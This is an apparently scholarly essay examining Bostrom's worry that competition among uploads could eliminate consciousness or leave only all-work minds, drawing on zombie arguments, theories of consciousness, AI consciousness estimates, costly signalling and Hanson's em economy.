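In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. In 1994 Todd Moody argued that a planet of zombies would give themselves away, because creatures with no inner life would never invent words such as "dreaming". Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, replied with a story about how zombies could come to use such words. The zombies notice that their companions sometimes walk into trees, so they start shouting warnings, and they call having their eyes pointed the right way "seeing". Their speech centres stay partly active while they recharge at night, and in the morning they recite the results and call them "dreams". A zombie philosopher might even wonder whether her neighbours were conscious.

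Flanagan and Polger defend "conscious inessentialism", the view that an unconscious system could in principle do any intelligent activity that people do consciously. They think undetectable zombies are very unlikely but that no law of nature forbids them, just as none forbids the Pope and Mother Teresa from having a picnic on the moon. This comparison overstates the case that zombies are possible. Physicists know the laws that govern a trip to the moon, but nobody knows the laws that connect brains with experience, so nobody can check whether those laws allow zombies.

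Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, denied that anyone had properly imagined a zombie. He compared it to imagining a body that does everything a healthy body does but lacks health. Health isn't a separate part that a surgeon could remove, and Dennett thought the same was true of consciousness. In *Zombies explained* (2000), Polger replied that even if zombies are possible, consciousness may still do something in people, just as real hearts do something even though artificial hearts are possible. If Dennett's argument works, it rules out only unconscious competitors that do everything a conscious mind does. A module that did one job well and nothing else could still be unconscious.

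Flanagan and Polger's harder question is why evolution produced conscious creatures at all. They found no good explanation. Pain makes animals avoid injury, but heat sensors wired directly to the muscles could do that. Lust makes people seek mates, but male luna moths fly miles towards a female's scent, and they might do just as well if they detected the chemical without experiencing a smell. Feelings might help a creature learn about dangers its ancestors never met, but computers learn too, and people learn a good deal unconsciously.

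They suspect that consciousness does help people learn and think because of how human brains happen to work. In Bostrom's scenario, an upload might need her consciousness because her brain evolved to rely on it, while a module that engineers designed from scratch might not.

In 1890 the psychologist William James argued that feelings must affect behaviour. People mostly enjoy things that are good for them, such as food, and suffer from things that harm them, such as burns. If feelings had no effects, an animal that enjoyed being burned but still fled from fire would survive as well as any other, so natural selection could not have matched pleasure to what helps and pain to what harms. This is good evidence that feelings affect what animals do, but it does not show that feeling is the only way, or the most efficient way, to produce the same behaviour.

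### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, grants that zombies may be logically possible but argues that the laws of nature probably rule out any that share a person's functional organization. By this he means the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts: which states each part can be in, and how these depend on the earlier states of the other parts and on signals from outside. His argument runs as follows:

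1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a woman's brain, with exactly the same organization, would feel nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn her brain into that copy by replacing her neurons one at a time with chips that respond just as the neurons did.
3. Somewhere along the way her experience would either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law has jumps like that.
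5. If it faded, there would be a stage at which she watched a basketball game, saw pale pink and sincerely insisted that the uniforms were bright red. She would be wrong about almost everything she experienced, although nothing was wrong with her reasoning.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the silicon copy is probably conscious.

In his second thought experiment, surgeons install a silicon duplicate of one of the woman's neural circuits and a switch between the two. If neurons and silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth could make an apple she was staring at look red, then blue, then red again, without her noticing any change.

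The philosopher John Searle has suggested that a person whose neurons were gradually replaced with silicon chips might notice her experience fading and want to cry out that she was going blind, while her voice calmly described a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in her brain could produce this new thought, since every part is doing what it did before. In *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, Mogensen suggests that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure, which together would allow experience to fade without anyone being badly mistaken about it. Chalmers claims only to have shown that the alternatives to his view are implausible.

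Chalmers's argument supports Bostrom's assumption that a faithful upload would be conscious. It also suggests that competition over hardware would not eliminate consciousness, since an upload who moved to cheaper chips and kept the same organization would keep her experiences. But if a silicon system is organized differently from the original, Chalmers writes, "the principle does not even come into play". Competition in Bostrom's scenario changes the organization, because uploads hire modules that work better than their own.

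Chalmers points out that experience fades in ordinary life, for example when someone falls asleep. The sleeper isn't mistaken about her experience, because her abilities and judgments fade along with it. The same could happen to a reorganized mind. Suppose an upload replaced her childhood memories with a searchable index, and then stopped saying that the smell of rain made her homesick. If her experience had faded too, she would not be mistaken about it, so the argument from mistaken judgments gives no reason to think it had survived.

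### Blindsight and habit

Damage to the brain's main visual area can leave people blind in part of their visual field. Some of these patients say they see nothing there, yet when researchers ask them to guess, they can correctly point to a light or say which way a line slants far more often than chance would predict. Neuroscientists call this blindsight, and many of them take it as proof that the brain can use visual information unconsciously.

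Several philosophers and psychologists went further and inferred what consciousness is for. They argued that because a thirsty blindsight patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of her visual field, consciousness must be what allows information to guide reasoning and action. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called this a fallacy. He distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and deliberate action. The patient lacks both, so her failure to reach for the water can't show which one she needs. Nobody has found a patient with phenomenal consciousness missing and access intact in this way, but Block imagined one with much better blindsight who had learned to guess without any prompting. She would find herself knowing that there was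 a glass on the left, and would pick it up, without any visual experience of it.

Chalmers reached a similar view in a later book. According to Braddock's *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, Chalmers thinks that the availability of information for controlling the whole system accounts for all the effects we might attribute to experience. Experience would then have no effects of its own, so selection could never act on it directly. It would last only where competition preserved whatever produced it.

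The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that blindsight is unconscious. Someone with a very faint and confusing visual experience might say "no" when a researcher asked whether she had seen anything, and still choose well between two options. If Phillips is right, blindsight is poor conscious vision in people who are cautious about claiming to see. Even if blindsight is unconscious, as it is usually understood to be, the patients see much worse than other people but have also lost brain tissue, so this is weak evidence that experience is useful.

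Practised skills seem to show that unconscious processing takes fewer resources than conscious processing. A learner has to think about every gear change, but an experienced driver can get home while planning dinner and remember nothing of the road. Practice makes the skill faster and frees attention for something else. However, the driver may have been conscious of the road throughout and forgotten it at once. She also starts paying attention again when a child runs into the street. If consciousness is useful mainly for unfamiliar problems, unconscious modules could take over whatever had become routine, and conscious minds would depend on a steady supply of new problems.

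### What the theories imply

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the brain as something like an economy of modules. Many specialized processors work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. On this theory, a colony of modules could be conscious if its members shared such a broadcast, but probably not if each passed its results only to the next module that needed them. Broadcasting allows combinations that nobody planned, but it is wasteful when the task is always the same, because most modules receive messages they can't use. Competition might therefore favour direct connections for routine work such as payroll and a workspace for inventing things. Flanagan and Polger would object that the theory doesn't explain why information that reaches a control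 centre should be conscious, when computers pass information around all the time.

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. Someone sees a red light consciously, for example, if her mind also registers that she is seeing it. Attention schema theory, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, traces consciousness to a simplified model that a system keeps of its own attention and uses to control it. If these theories are right, competition might preserve consciousness, because keeping track of oneself is useful. A radiologist who knows which of her judgments are guesses can order a second scan. But an upload could use a separate module to check its work, and then perhaps neither the upload nor the module would represent itself as seeing anything.

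Under neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, not on what it computes. A system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another in ways that would be lost if the system were divided. Ordinary digital computers have very little of this integration, whatever software they run. If the theory is right, uploads on such computers would hardly be conscious, so competition would have little consciousness to select away.

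According to integrated information theory, a network whose signals only flow forward has no integration and so is not conscious, but with enough parts it can reproduce the behaviour of an integrated network for a limited time. In simulations that Larissa Albantakis, Giulio Tononi and colleagues published in 2014, small artificial creatures with only a few parts in their brains evolved to play a block-catching game, and those that faced harder versions tended to evolve more integration. A conscious design may therefore be more efficient when parts are scarce. We can infer little from this about a civilization with plenty of parts, and many neuroscientists reject the theory.

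Searle's biological naturalism holds that consciousness depends on specific properties of living tissue, as digestion depends on a stomach. If so, an upload would talk and work like the person it was copied from but feel nothing. The loss of consciousness that Bostrom feared from competition would begin with the first person who uploaded, and the posthuman world could lack consciousness even if every upload kept its friendships and leisure.

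Illusionists think that feelings, understood as private qualities over and above what the brain does, do not exist. *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia* (Chrisley and Sloman, 2016) attributes this claim to Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish. In the illusionist view, brain processes convince people that they have such qualities. *No ghost in the machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the opposing view with gold and pyrite, where one lump is gold and the other only looks like it, whether or not anyone can tell. If there is no such hidden fact about minds, it makes no sense to ask whether a module that behaves in every way as if it were suffering "really" suffers.

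This would not remove Bostrom's worry, because an economy could still lose the processes that make pain matter to people and music worth hearing. The worry would also remain if experience is identical to certain functions that carry information and control behaviour, as *Function and Phenomenology* (1995) holds. Nobody could then remove experience and keep those functions, but a firm might find that it needed neither.

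### Could a firm be conscious?

Bostrom's posthuman world counts as uninhabited only if its vast colonies of modules are not conscious as wholes. He supports the view that they are not by comparing them to corporations and states, which people generally assume have no consciousness beyond that of their members.

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, uses two imaginary species to challenge materialists' intuitions about what can be conscious. Materialists think that people are conscious because the matter in their brains has the right organization. One species is a squid-like animal whose brain is spread over a thousand detachable tentacles, which stay in contact by light signals when it sends them across the ocean. The other looks like a woolly mammoth and enjoys Shakespeare, but its head and hump contain ten million insects instead of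 neurons. A materialist who met these creatures would presumably accept that they were conscious, since they talk about their feelings as people do. If so, a conscious mind doesn't need to be in one piece, and its parts can be animals.

Schwitzgebel then compares the United States with a brain. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 in total. The country has about 3 × 10^8 people with about 10^8 light-sensitive cells in each eye. If one three-hundredth of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, this also comes to about 10^14 connections. The country uses this information to pursue goals and protect itself. It watches for asteroids, counts its own population and announces its opinions to other countries. Schwitzgebel thinks it responds to threats at least as intelligently as a small mammal, and most materialists believe rabbits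 are conscious.

Philosophers have tried several ways to avoid Schwitzgebel's conclusion. Chalmers suggested to him, without endorsing the idea, that a country's abilities come mostly from the abilities of its citizens and only slightly from the relations between them. Tononi holds that when one integrated system contains another, only the more integrated one is conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that a large enough election could then make every voter unconscious, and that one more mailed ballot might be enough to cause this. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, uses Tononi's theory to argue tentatively that organizations lack consciousness, while *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious.

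In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher François Kammerer proposed a principle to exclude group minds. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle seemed ad hoc, might not exclude existing groups, and would make a group's consciousness depend on structural details inside its members.

These objections are much weaker against Bostrom's colonies than against the United States. Simple modules would contribute little intelligence, so a colony's abilities would come mainly from how it connected them, and unconscious modules could not be more conscious than the whole. Fast digital links would also provide the quick, synchronized signals that the philosopher Andy Clark suggests consciousness requires, and that people can't exchange with one another. A materialist could therefore deny that the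 United States is conscious and still think that a colony of modules would be.

Some readers will doubt materialism rather than accept Schwitzgebel's conclusion. Even if he is right, a conscious colony might not be a worthwhile replacement for the people it displaced. Schwitzgebel declines to guess what it feels like for a country to enforce an embargo, and nobody knows whether a conscious bookkeeping firm would enjoy anything.

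### What would removing consciousness save?

Michael Wilson and Jeff Medina argued about the disadvantages of consciousness on the SL4 mailing list in 2004. Medina conceded that pain can interfere with thinking, but he blamed the link between the experience and the behaviour, which engineers might change while leaving the experience alone. Wilson answered that such links are a large part of what makes an experience what it is. If he is right, making pain less distracting would also change how it feels, though it would not necessarily remove the feeling altogether.

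Medina also doubted that anyone could remove consciousness from a sufficiently intelligent mind that reflects on itself. Wilson thought it was possible "(if silly)". He argued that an ideal reasoner would understand its own workings better than a person does, so removing human subjectivity need not remove self-knowledge. But Wilson used "subjectivity" to mean the biases, blind spots and misleading self-images that make people feel like single selves with free will. He gave no argument that a mind without these would feel nothing, and he admitted that he couldn't tell whether a mind that was part human and part ideal reasoner would have subjectivity.

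Wilson saw "massive, possibly indefinite" scope for improving minds without removing subjectivity, but he thought such minds would never quite match an ideal reasoner. That gap would matter most to uploads living near subsistence.

He also said that a mind without feelings would lack human empathy, which works by connecting another person's feelings to one's own. Such a mind would have to predict other people by abstract simulation, which he thought possible given enough computing power. If this simulation needed a lot of computing power, consciousness might be more efficient for anyone who dealt with human-like minds all day, such as a nurse or a diplomat. That advantage would shrink as there were fewer human-like minds to deal with.

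Transhumanists had been disputing this for years. A 1999 post to the Extropians mailing list argued that an AI with experiences would be easier to build than one without, given what evolution had built. Another post that year objected that an AI with feelings would be a bad choice for a trip to Mars because it would get frightened and lonely. The evolutionary argument is suggestive, but evolution worked with neurons and could only modify existing animals, so the design it reached first may not be the easiest for engineers to build.

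Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006) is the best-known fictional version of the idea that consciousness wastes resources. Its astronauts meet aliens that are far more intelligent than humans but not conscious. The aliens interpret human chatter as an attack, because decoding it uses up resources and yields nothing of value. The story makes the possibility vivid, but Watts was free to stipulate that consciousness uses more resources than its benefits justify.

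### Evidence from present AI

Flanagan and Polger wrote in 1995 that AI researchers had helped by "creating zombies in our midst". The machines of that time could do little, so they revealed little about competition with people. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming describes AI's recent advances in mathematics as staggering. If such systems feel nothing, they are direct evidence that a great deal of valuable thinking does not need consciousness. If they do feel, consciousness may come with intelligence whether or not engineers aim for it, and Bostrom's first scenario would be much less likely.

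Opinions differ widely on whether current AI systems are conscious. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argued that the possibility that the leading systems are conscious could no longer reasonably be dismissed. *Is AI Conscious?* (ScienceAlert, 2026) reports that Richard Dawkins suggested in a May opinion piece that the chatbot Claude may be conscious. *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (Sandle, 2026) reports that the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who made the phrase "what it is like" famous, rejects the idea of conscious chatbots. Fleming finds both "of course not" and "probably already" dubious.

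Surveys mostly show that people who study the question are sceptical about existing systems but not about future ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 proposal by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues to turn scientific theories of consciousness into a checklist of properties to look for in a machine. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1 percent chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, a 25 percent chance that it would exist by 2034 and a 70 percent chance by 2100.

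Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined the evidence under many theories. They concluded that it counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and much more strongly against consciousness in simpler AI systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives their median estimate of the probability that the language models were conscious as about 8 percent, down from a starting point of about 17 percent. This drop means the evidence was only about 2.4 times as likely if the models were unconscious as if they were conscious, which is weak evidence by the standards of most sciences.

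*From cacophony to hierarchy* also shows how much estimates of machine consciousness depend on theory. One reading of the evidence, favourable to language models, gave a probability of 0.793 that current systems are conscious. With the same evidence, the probability fell to 0.099 when the calculation changed only the weight it gave to different levels of description, such as a system's outward abilities or its inner structure. Better measurements of AI systems would not settle the disagreement by themselves.

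We may learn more from the direction of AI engineering than from judging whether current systems are conscious. Chalmers has listed things that language models seemed to lack, including senses, a body, models of themselves, feedback between later and earlier processing, a global workspace and unified agency. Several of these would plausibly make an AI system more useful. On some functional theories, firms that added them for commercial reasons would be moving towards conscious AI, while on biological theories they would only be making unconscious systems more capable.

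Markets may also reward systems for seeming conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that people attribute human-like consciousness to AI whether or not the AI has it, and a lonely customer will probably prefer a companion that appears to care. In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft warned against building "seemingly conscious AI". But a company that wanted to avoid awkward questions might train its systems to deny having feelings. In both cases the market would influence what systems say about themselves, so their statements would be poor evidence of what they feel.

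Even customers who want a conscious companion might not get one. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers can't judge quality, bad products can drive out good ones. Suppose a conscious companion costs 12 units to make and customers would pay 20 for it if they could tell it was conscious. An imitation that only seems conscious costs 8, and customers would pay 10 for it if they could tell it wasn't. If half the companions on sale are conscious, customers will pay 15 for any of them, so a maker earns 3 on a conscious companion and 7 on an imitation, and imitations will spread. Once fewer than a fifth of companions are conscious, the price will fall below 12 and nobody will make conscious ones, even though customers would have paid enough to cover their cost if they could identify them. A reliable test for consciousness would prevent this. The problem also wouldn't arise if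 the cheapest way to make a companion seem conscious were to make it conscious.

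## Would play, art and love survive constant competition?

If every capable mind had to be conscious, Bostrom's first scenario could not happen, but his second, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", still could. In that scenario, everyone may be conscious, but the minds that multiply fastest do nothing except work.

Bostrom suggests that much of the meaning of human life comes from enjoying things for their own sake, such as humour, love, art, sex, food and drink, parenting, conversation, games, literature and scientific discovery. People enjoy these things because doing so helped their ancestors to survive and have children. Hanson had made the same point in 1994 about the human liking for comfort, adventure and friendship. Neither thought that what suited those ancestors would necessarily suit uploads. Bostrom imagines that the fittest way to live might turn out to be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery",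 repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, equivalent to ten dollars on sales of a billion.

The loss of play, art and love is a separate danger from the loss of consciousness, and evidence about zombies or chatbots does not bear on it. It could also be worse, because conscious workers without these things might hate every hour of their lives, while an economy of unconscious modules would contain no suffering.

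### Showing off

Near subsistence, a habit that uses a lot of resources has to bring benefits that make up for them. Music and jokes might do that by impressing other people. Most wild animals also live close to subsistence, yet peacocks still grow enormous tails, so poverty alone would not end display.

The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi explained such extravagance in 1975 with his handicap principle. A long tail is heavy and attracts predators, so a sickly peacock could not survive with one. Peahens that prefer long tails therefore get healthy mates. Many biologists doubted this could work until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. He showed that evolution can sustain honest displays if the same display harms a poor-quality animal more than a good one.

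In a simple example, running an upload costs 100 units a year. A skilled upload earns 130 and an unskilled one 105, but a firm looking for a partner can't tell them apart. The partnership would pay an extra 30. Composing and performing a string quartet uses computing worth 20. The skilled upload would have 110 left, enough to keep running. With the partnership she would end up with 140, which is 10 more than if she hadn't performed. The unskilled upload would have only 85 left and would have to shut down before the partnership paid anything. The firm can therefore treat a quartet as proof of skill, even though it has no use for music. If a quartet cost only 4 units, both uploads could afford one, and the firm couldn't use it to tell them apart.

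Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that much of human culture, including humour, music, art and eloquence, evolved largely as courtship displays. These displays advertise a good brain as a peacock's tail advertises a healthy bird. If he is right, much of what is on Bostrom's list evolved because potential mates rewarded it.

Bostrom admits that display might preserve play, and even consciousness, in the far future, but he gives three reasons for doubt. One is that uploads reproduce by copying, so they have no need to attract a mate. This is a better answer to Miller than to Zahavi, whose principle covers display to any audience, including allies, rivals and employers. Someone would also still choose which uploads to copy. Uploads in Hanson's economy would compete for lenders much as peacocks compete for peahens, but lenders would depend less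 on display because they could check an upload's accounts.

### What could an auditor find out?

Bostrom's next reason is that posthumans might have cheaper ways to prove what they are like. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches. He suggests that future auditors might inspect a mind directly and certify what they found. A certificate could be as hard to fake as a peacock's tail and much cheaper for an honest applicant. If an audit cost the skilled upload 1 unit, she would end up with 159 instead of 140 and would have no financial reason to write another quartet.

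Loyalty looks harder to check than arithmetic or a bank balance, because it depends on what someone would do if they could gain from betrayal. People demonstrate it by spending time and money on one another, and a good deal of love and friendship consists of doing so. But uploads could test loyalty in ways that humans can't. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects uploads to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot distinguish from reality, so an upload offered a bribe could never be sure that the offer was genuine. Bostrom suggests that mind-scanning and control over motivation might let posthumans prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. If either method worked, it would reveal loyalty better than years of gifts. Proof of loyalty might go out of date as the mind learned, unless the technology also fixed the loyalty in place.

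Some uploads would refuse an inspection, since an auditor who can read a mind might be able to steal it. Hanson thinks most uploads would fear such theft because it could lead to slavery and torture. He also describes a device that could help, in which two people each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer. The copies can talk frankly, and the computer outputs only a single yes or no. His example is a president who wants to justify a war without revealing state secrets, but an upload worried about theft could use the same device with an auditor, as long as the seal was secure.

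Originality is the hardest quality to audit. An auditor can confirm that a mind has had good ideas, but can find out whether it will have more only by letting it try, and the attempt is itself a display. A composer would prove her originality by writing new music, but an engineer would prove hers by designing an engine, so her employer would not need art as evidence. Among humans, a witty poem is some evidence of general intelligence, which employers can't easily measure in other ways, but a firm hiring a posthuman engineer could run a copy of her on the job for a month. The difficulty of auditing originality might therefore preserve art among professional artists, but not among everyone else.

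Reputation would further reduce the need to show off. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a clan, and since a small number of clans would do most of the work, people would know what to expect from any member. He concludes that ems would show off less than humans do, because they would be poorer and better known to one another. A clan might still pay a few young members to do something impressive that the others could boast about. If one member of a million-copy clan spent 5,000 hours writing a symphony, that would average eighteen seconds per copy. Display that takes so little of a clan's time could survive fierce competition, but only one of the million copies would have had the experience of writing the symphony.

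### Nightingales and toads

Bostrom's remaining reason for doubt is that extravagant displays may have no value in themselves. He quotes the archaeologist Eric Kansa on the potlatches of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, ceremonies at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. Bostrom thinks music, humour and poetry improve people's lives apart from any social advantage, but he doubts that fashion or the macho posturing that leads to gang violence does. Posthuman displays might be of either kind.

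Computers already produce something like the croak. The computers that maintain the digital currency Bitcoin solve puzzles that nobody enjoys and whose answers have no other use, to prove that they have spent electricity. The proof is reliable because it is expensive to fake.

But the form of a display limits what it can prove. A chief could prove his wealth by burning blankets, but an upload who wants to prove that she is funny has to make somebody laugh. If posthumans needed to advertise wit or tenderness, some of their displays would probably be worth having, whereas if they only needed to advertise wealth, they could simply waste electricity. Kansa also recognizes that some costly signals provide public goods. For example, a rich upload might build a concert hall for her rivals to impress them.

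### Learning to love the work

If competition put an end to concerts, uploads might come to enjoy accountancy just as much. Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* raises this possibility while criticizing the idea that superintelligent machines would naturally devote themselves to intellectual and spiritual pursuits. He asks why a mind that could attach pleasure to any activity would not choose one with a practical purpose, though he adds that there might be many subtle answers.

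One difficulty is that enjoyment wears off. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto on HedWeb for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, the philosopher David Pearce argues that feedback mechanisms in the brain would leave most people sometimes bored or depressed even in a new Garden of Eden. Copies of human brains would inherit these mechanisms, so an upload who loved bookkeeping in her first year might be sick of it by her third. Engineers might alter the mechanisms. If not, her employer could start each morning with a copy of her saved during the first week.

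Another difficulty is that a mind that can alter itself can get pleasure without working for it. Bostrom calls a system "autopotent" if it has complete knowledge of itself and complete power over itself. If offered pleasure for solving a physics problem, such a system could switch on the pleasure and ignore the problem. Uploads who did this would earn nothing and soon disappear, leaving those who cared about the problem itself or refused to alter their own motives. But a mind that wants a problem solved will work on it whether or not it enjoys the work, so competition would preserve the enjoyment only if happy minds worked better.

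Bostrom returned to this question in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He warns readers not to answer by imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again. Owners could adjust an upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs, so they would choose whichever mood was most productive. Cheerful workers might be too fond of fanciful ideas, and an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might suit most jobs better. He presents this as a possibility that nobody has ruled out.

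In his review for Econlib, Caplan suspects that owners would threaten uploads with hunger, exhaustion and pain. Hanson argues in his book that pain is probably not much use in advanced industrial jobs, since employers rarely use it today. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that fear of execution strongly motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. He is right that modern offices are poor evidence about workers who cannot leave. But an owner who can copy anyone has little reason to terrify a reluctant worker, since a willing one costs no more to copy, and Caplan expects the copied uploads to be docile. This gives some reason to expect contentment, though a willing worker may not be happy.

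### The happy bookkeeper

An upload might spend all her time reconciling accounts, love doing it, and have no friends or other interests. Whether the world would lose anything by replacing a poet with her depends on what makes a life go well.

Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain matter. Pearce, who sees value as a quality of experience, could accept the exchange without regret if the poet's successor were as happy as the poet. He could still object if competition had kept her less happy than she could have been, because more happiness would have slowed her down.

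According to desire theories, people's lives go well when they get what they want. The bookkeeper wants the accounts to balance, and they do. Many desire theorists count only the wishes a person would have if fully informed, so they would ask whether the bookkeeper would want music if she had heard some. She might not, but perhaps only because her makers had removed her ability to enjoy it.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and beauty, make a life better even if the person living it doesn't want them. The bookkeeper lacks most of these, so on this view her life is missing a great deal, however much she enjoys it. Bostrom's list of valued activities seems closest to this view, although he speaks of *enjoying* them, which suggests he thinks pleasure matters too. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) counts the ability to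 appreciate music and humour among the central human capacities, along with the ability to enjoy life. He calls a being posthuman if it far surpasses humans in at least one such capacity, so the bookkeeper could qualify through her reasoning alone, even if she couldn't appreciate music.

It isn't obvious whether she counts as a eudaemonic agent, because she is conscious and may love bookkeeping for its own sake but has none of the hobbies Bostrom had in mind. We could test whether she values the activity itself by offering her a button that finishes the accounts instantly. In *High Challenge*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes goals like curing cancer, where the result matters far more than the process, from activities that are valuable while they last. He thinks only the second kind could keep a civilization happy in the long run.

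If the bookkeeper refused to press the button, it would be hard to say why her life was worse than a devoted chess player's. But she would presumably also refuse faster software, and a rival who accepted it would take her clients. Competition therefore favours workers who care about output, who would press the button and drop any method they enjoyed for a better one. Attaching pleasure to work might preserve happiness, but it would not easily preserve activities that people pursue for their own sake.

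### How much leisure would uploads have?

Hanson expects uploads, which he calls ems, to have less leisure than people have now, though still some. He guesses that they would work about twelve hours of each day they experience. Their wages would be close to subsistence, and employers would copy the most productive people, who already tend to be workaholics who like their jobs. But in a talk about *The Age of Em*, he says that a larger economy could spend more on art and music, since a song costs no more to write for a billion listeners than for a thousand.

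Hanson also thinks ems might lose some of their inclination for art, sex or parenting, but probably not the capacity for them, because brains are too complex for engineers to redesign safely. Ems would probably still want sex and romance even though they would not need sex to reproduce. These predictions do not contradict Bostrom's scenario, because Hanson assumes that engineers can make only small changes to minds, while Bostrom asks what would happen once they could do much more.

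Copies would also share the leisure unevenly, which the figure of twelve hours doesn't reflect. Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for twenty years. Each morning he splits into a thousand copies, who each do a two-hour job, and only one of them survives to the next day. If that one has fourteen more waking hours, the copies together live through 2,000 hours of work and 14 of leisure every day. More than 99 percent of their time is work, but every copy remembers a life of mostly leisure. Hanson calls this misremembering, and says that ems would know the truth if asked. He expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work.

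Play would be just as unevenly distributed. Young animals practise fighting and hunting through play, but a copy needs no childhood of its own. Hanson expects em children to be rare and to live somewhat like celebrities, because so many later copies would remember their lives. A million workers might remember the same childhood summer on a beach, even though very few ems would be playing at any given time.

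To guess which pleasures long hours would squeeze out, Hanson compared weekdays with weekends in a 2010 survey of how Americans aged 15 and over spend their time. These figures, converted to minutes a day, come from his post *Seeking What Work Cuts Stories*:

| Activity | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 238 | 71 |
| Sleeping | 503 | 560 |
| Eating and drinking | 66 | 72 |
| Watching television | 151 | 194 |
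| Sport and exercise | 19 | 24 |
| Socializing | 33 | 64 |
| Religion | 5 | 19 |
| Arts and entertainment | 3 | 9 |

On working days people spend about half as much time with friends and a third as much on the arts as on days off, but they watch only about a fifth less television. Some of this is due to scheduling, since churches hold services on Sundays and people can put off a concert until Saturday, so the figures are only a rough guide to lives without weekends. Hanson also asked readers who worked eighty hours a week or more about their experiences. One, who was doing research and applying for grants while caring for a three-year-old, answered that "that nonsense" would stop in a few months, but an upload on subsistence wages could not stop so easily.

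### Hagen's objections

Some people would not mind such a future. Sebastian Hagen, who told the SL4 list that he might turn himself into an all-work mind soon after uploading, explained why in remarks that Wilson quotes. He did not see what humour, friendship or sport had to do with the value of human life. He wanted to pursue whatever had objective moral importance and, since he did not know what that was, thought the best plan was to apply more intelligence to the question. He objected that Bostrom's policies could waste a great deal of problem-solving ability and would penalize some of his possible future selves, though he admitted that this probably biased him. He also asked by what right people declare a society morally insignificant when they understand neither the society nor objective morality.

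Wilson replied by asking what human life consists of, if not the activities on Bostrom's list. Once somebody had dealt with competition, he wrote, lower efficiency would only mean that things took longer, so "what's the hurry?" He thought it was confused to look for purposes built into the structure of the universe. As for the right to judge, he answered that people who try to prevent extinction are already choosing between possible futures and have to decide which they want. He argued that humanity's present wishes should shape its future, just as Hagen's present wishes should shape his future self.

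He also told Hagen that "All-Work-And-No-Fun" could mean that an upload merely stopped wanting leisure, which would change its goals, or that it removed its subjectivity, which would completely change how it reasoned. Wilson thought nobody should be free to create minds without subjectivity and let them claim resources unless everyone affected understood and approved of the consequences.

Hagen's question about rights applies better to Bostrom's second scenario than to his first. Bostrom denied moral significance only to a society in which nobody was conscious. Conscious workers might have thought carefully about their lives and preferred them to ours, and outsiders who called those lives impoverished would need a good reason to overrule them. Wilson explains why people today may prefer a future with friendship and music, but does not show that such a future is better. If the wishes of the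 living settle the matter, a later population of mostly workaholics could reject friendship and music on the same grounds.

Hagen would give up play to discover what matters, but play itself might matter. A mind that had removed its own interest in play might be less likely to discover this, and might not want its old interests back if it did.

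## What being outcompeted means, and whether it must happen

Minds that only worked would outcompete eudaemonic agents, the minds that played, if they multiplied faster. Bostrom points out that this could mean two things. The eudaemonic agents might gradually lose the resources they live on and die out, as usually happens when one type of organism outcompetes another. Or they might survive indefinitely while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking.

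Farmers outcompeted hunter-gatherers. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes early farmers as more malnourished and diseased than foragers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. On the continents, hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, take up farming or die. On a few remote islands, perhaps including the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, they survived because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Some Andaman islanders still live this way, but hunter-gatherers, who once made up all of humanity, are now a tiny fraction of it.

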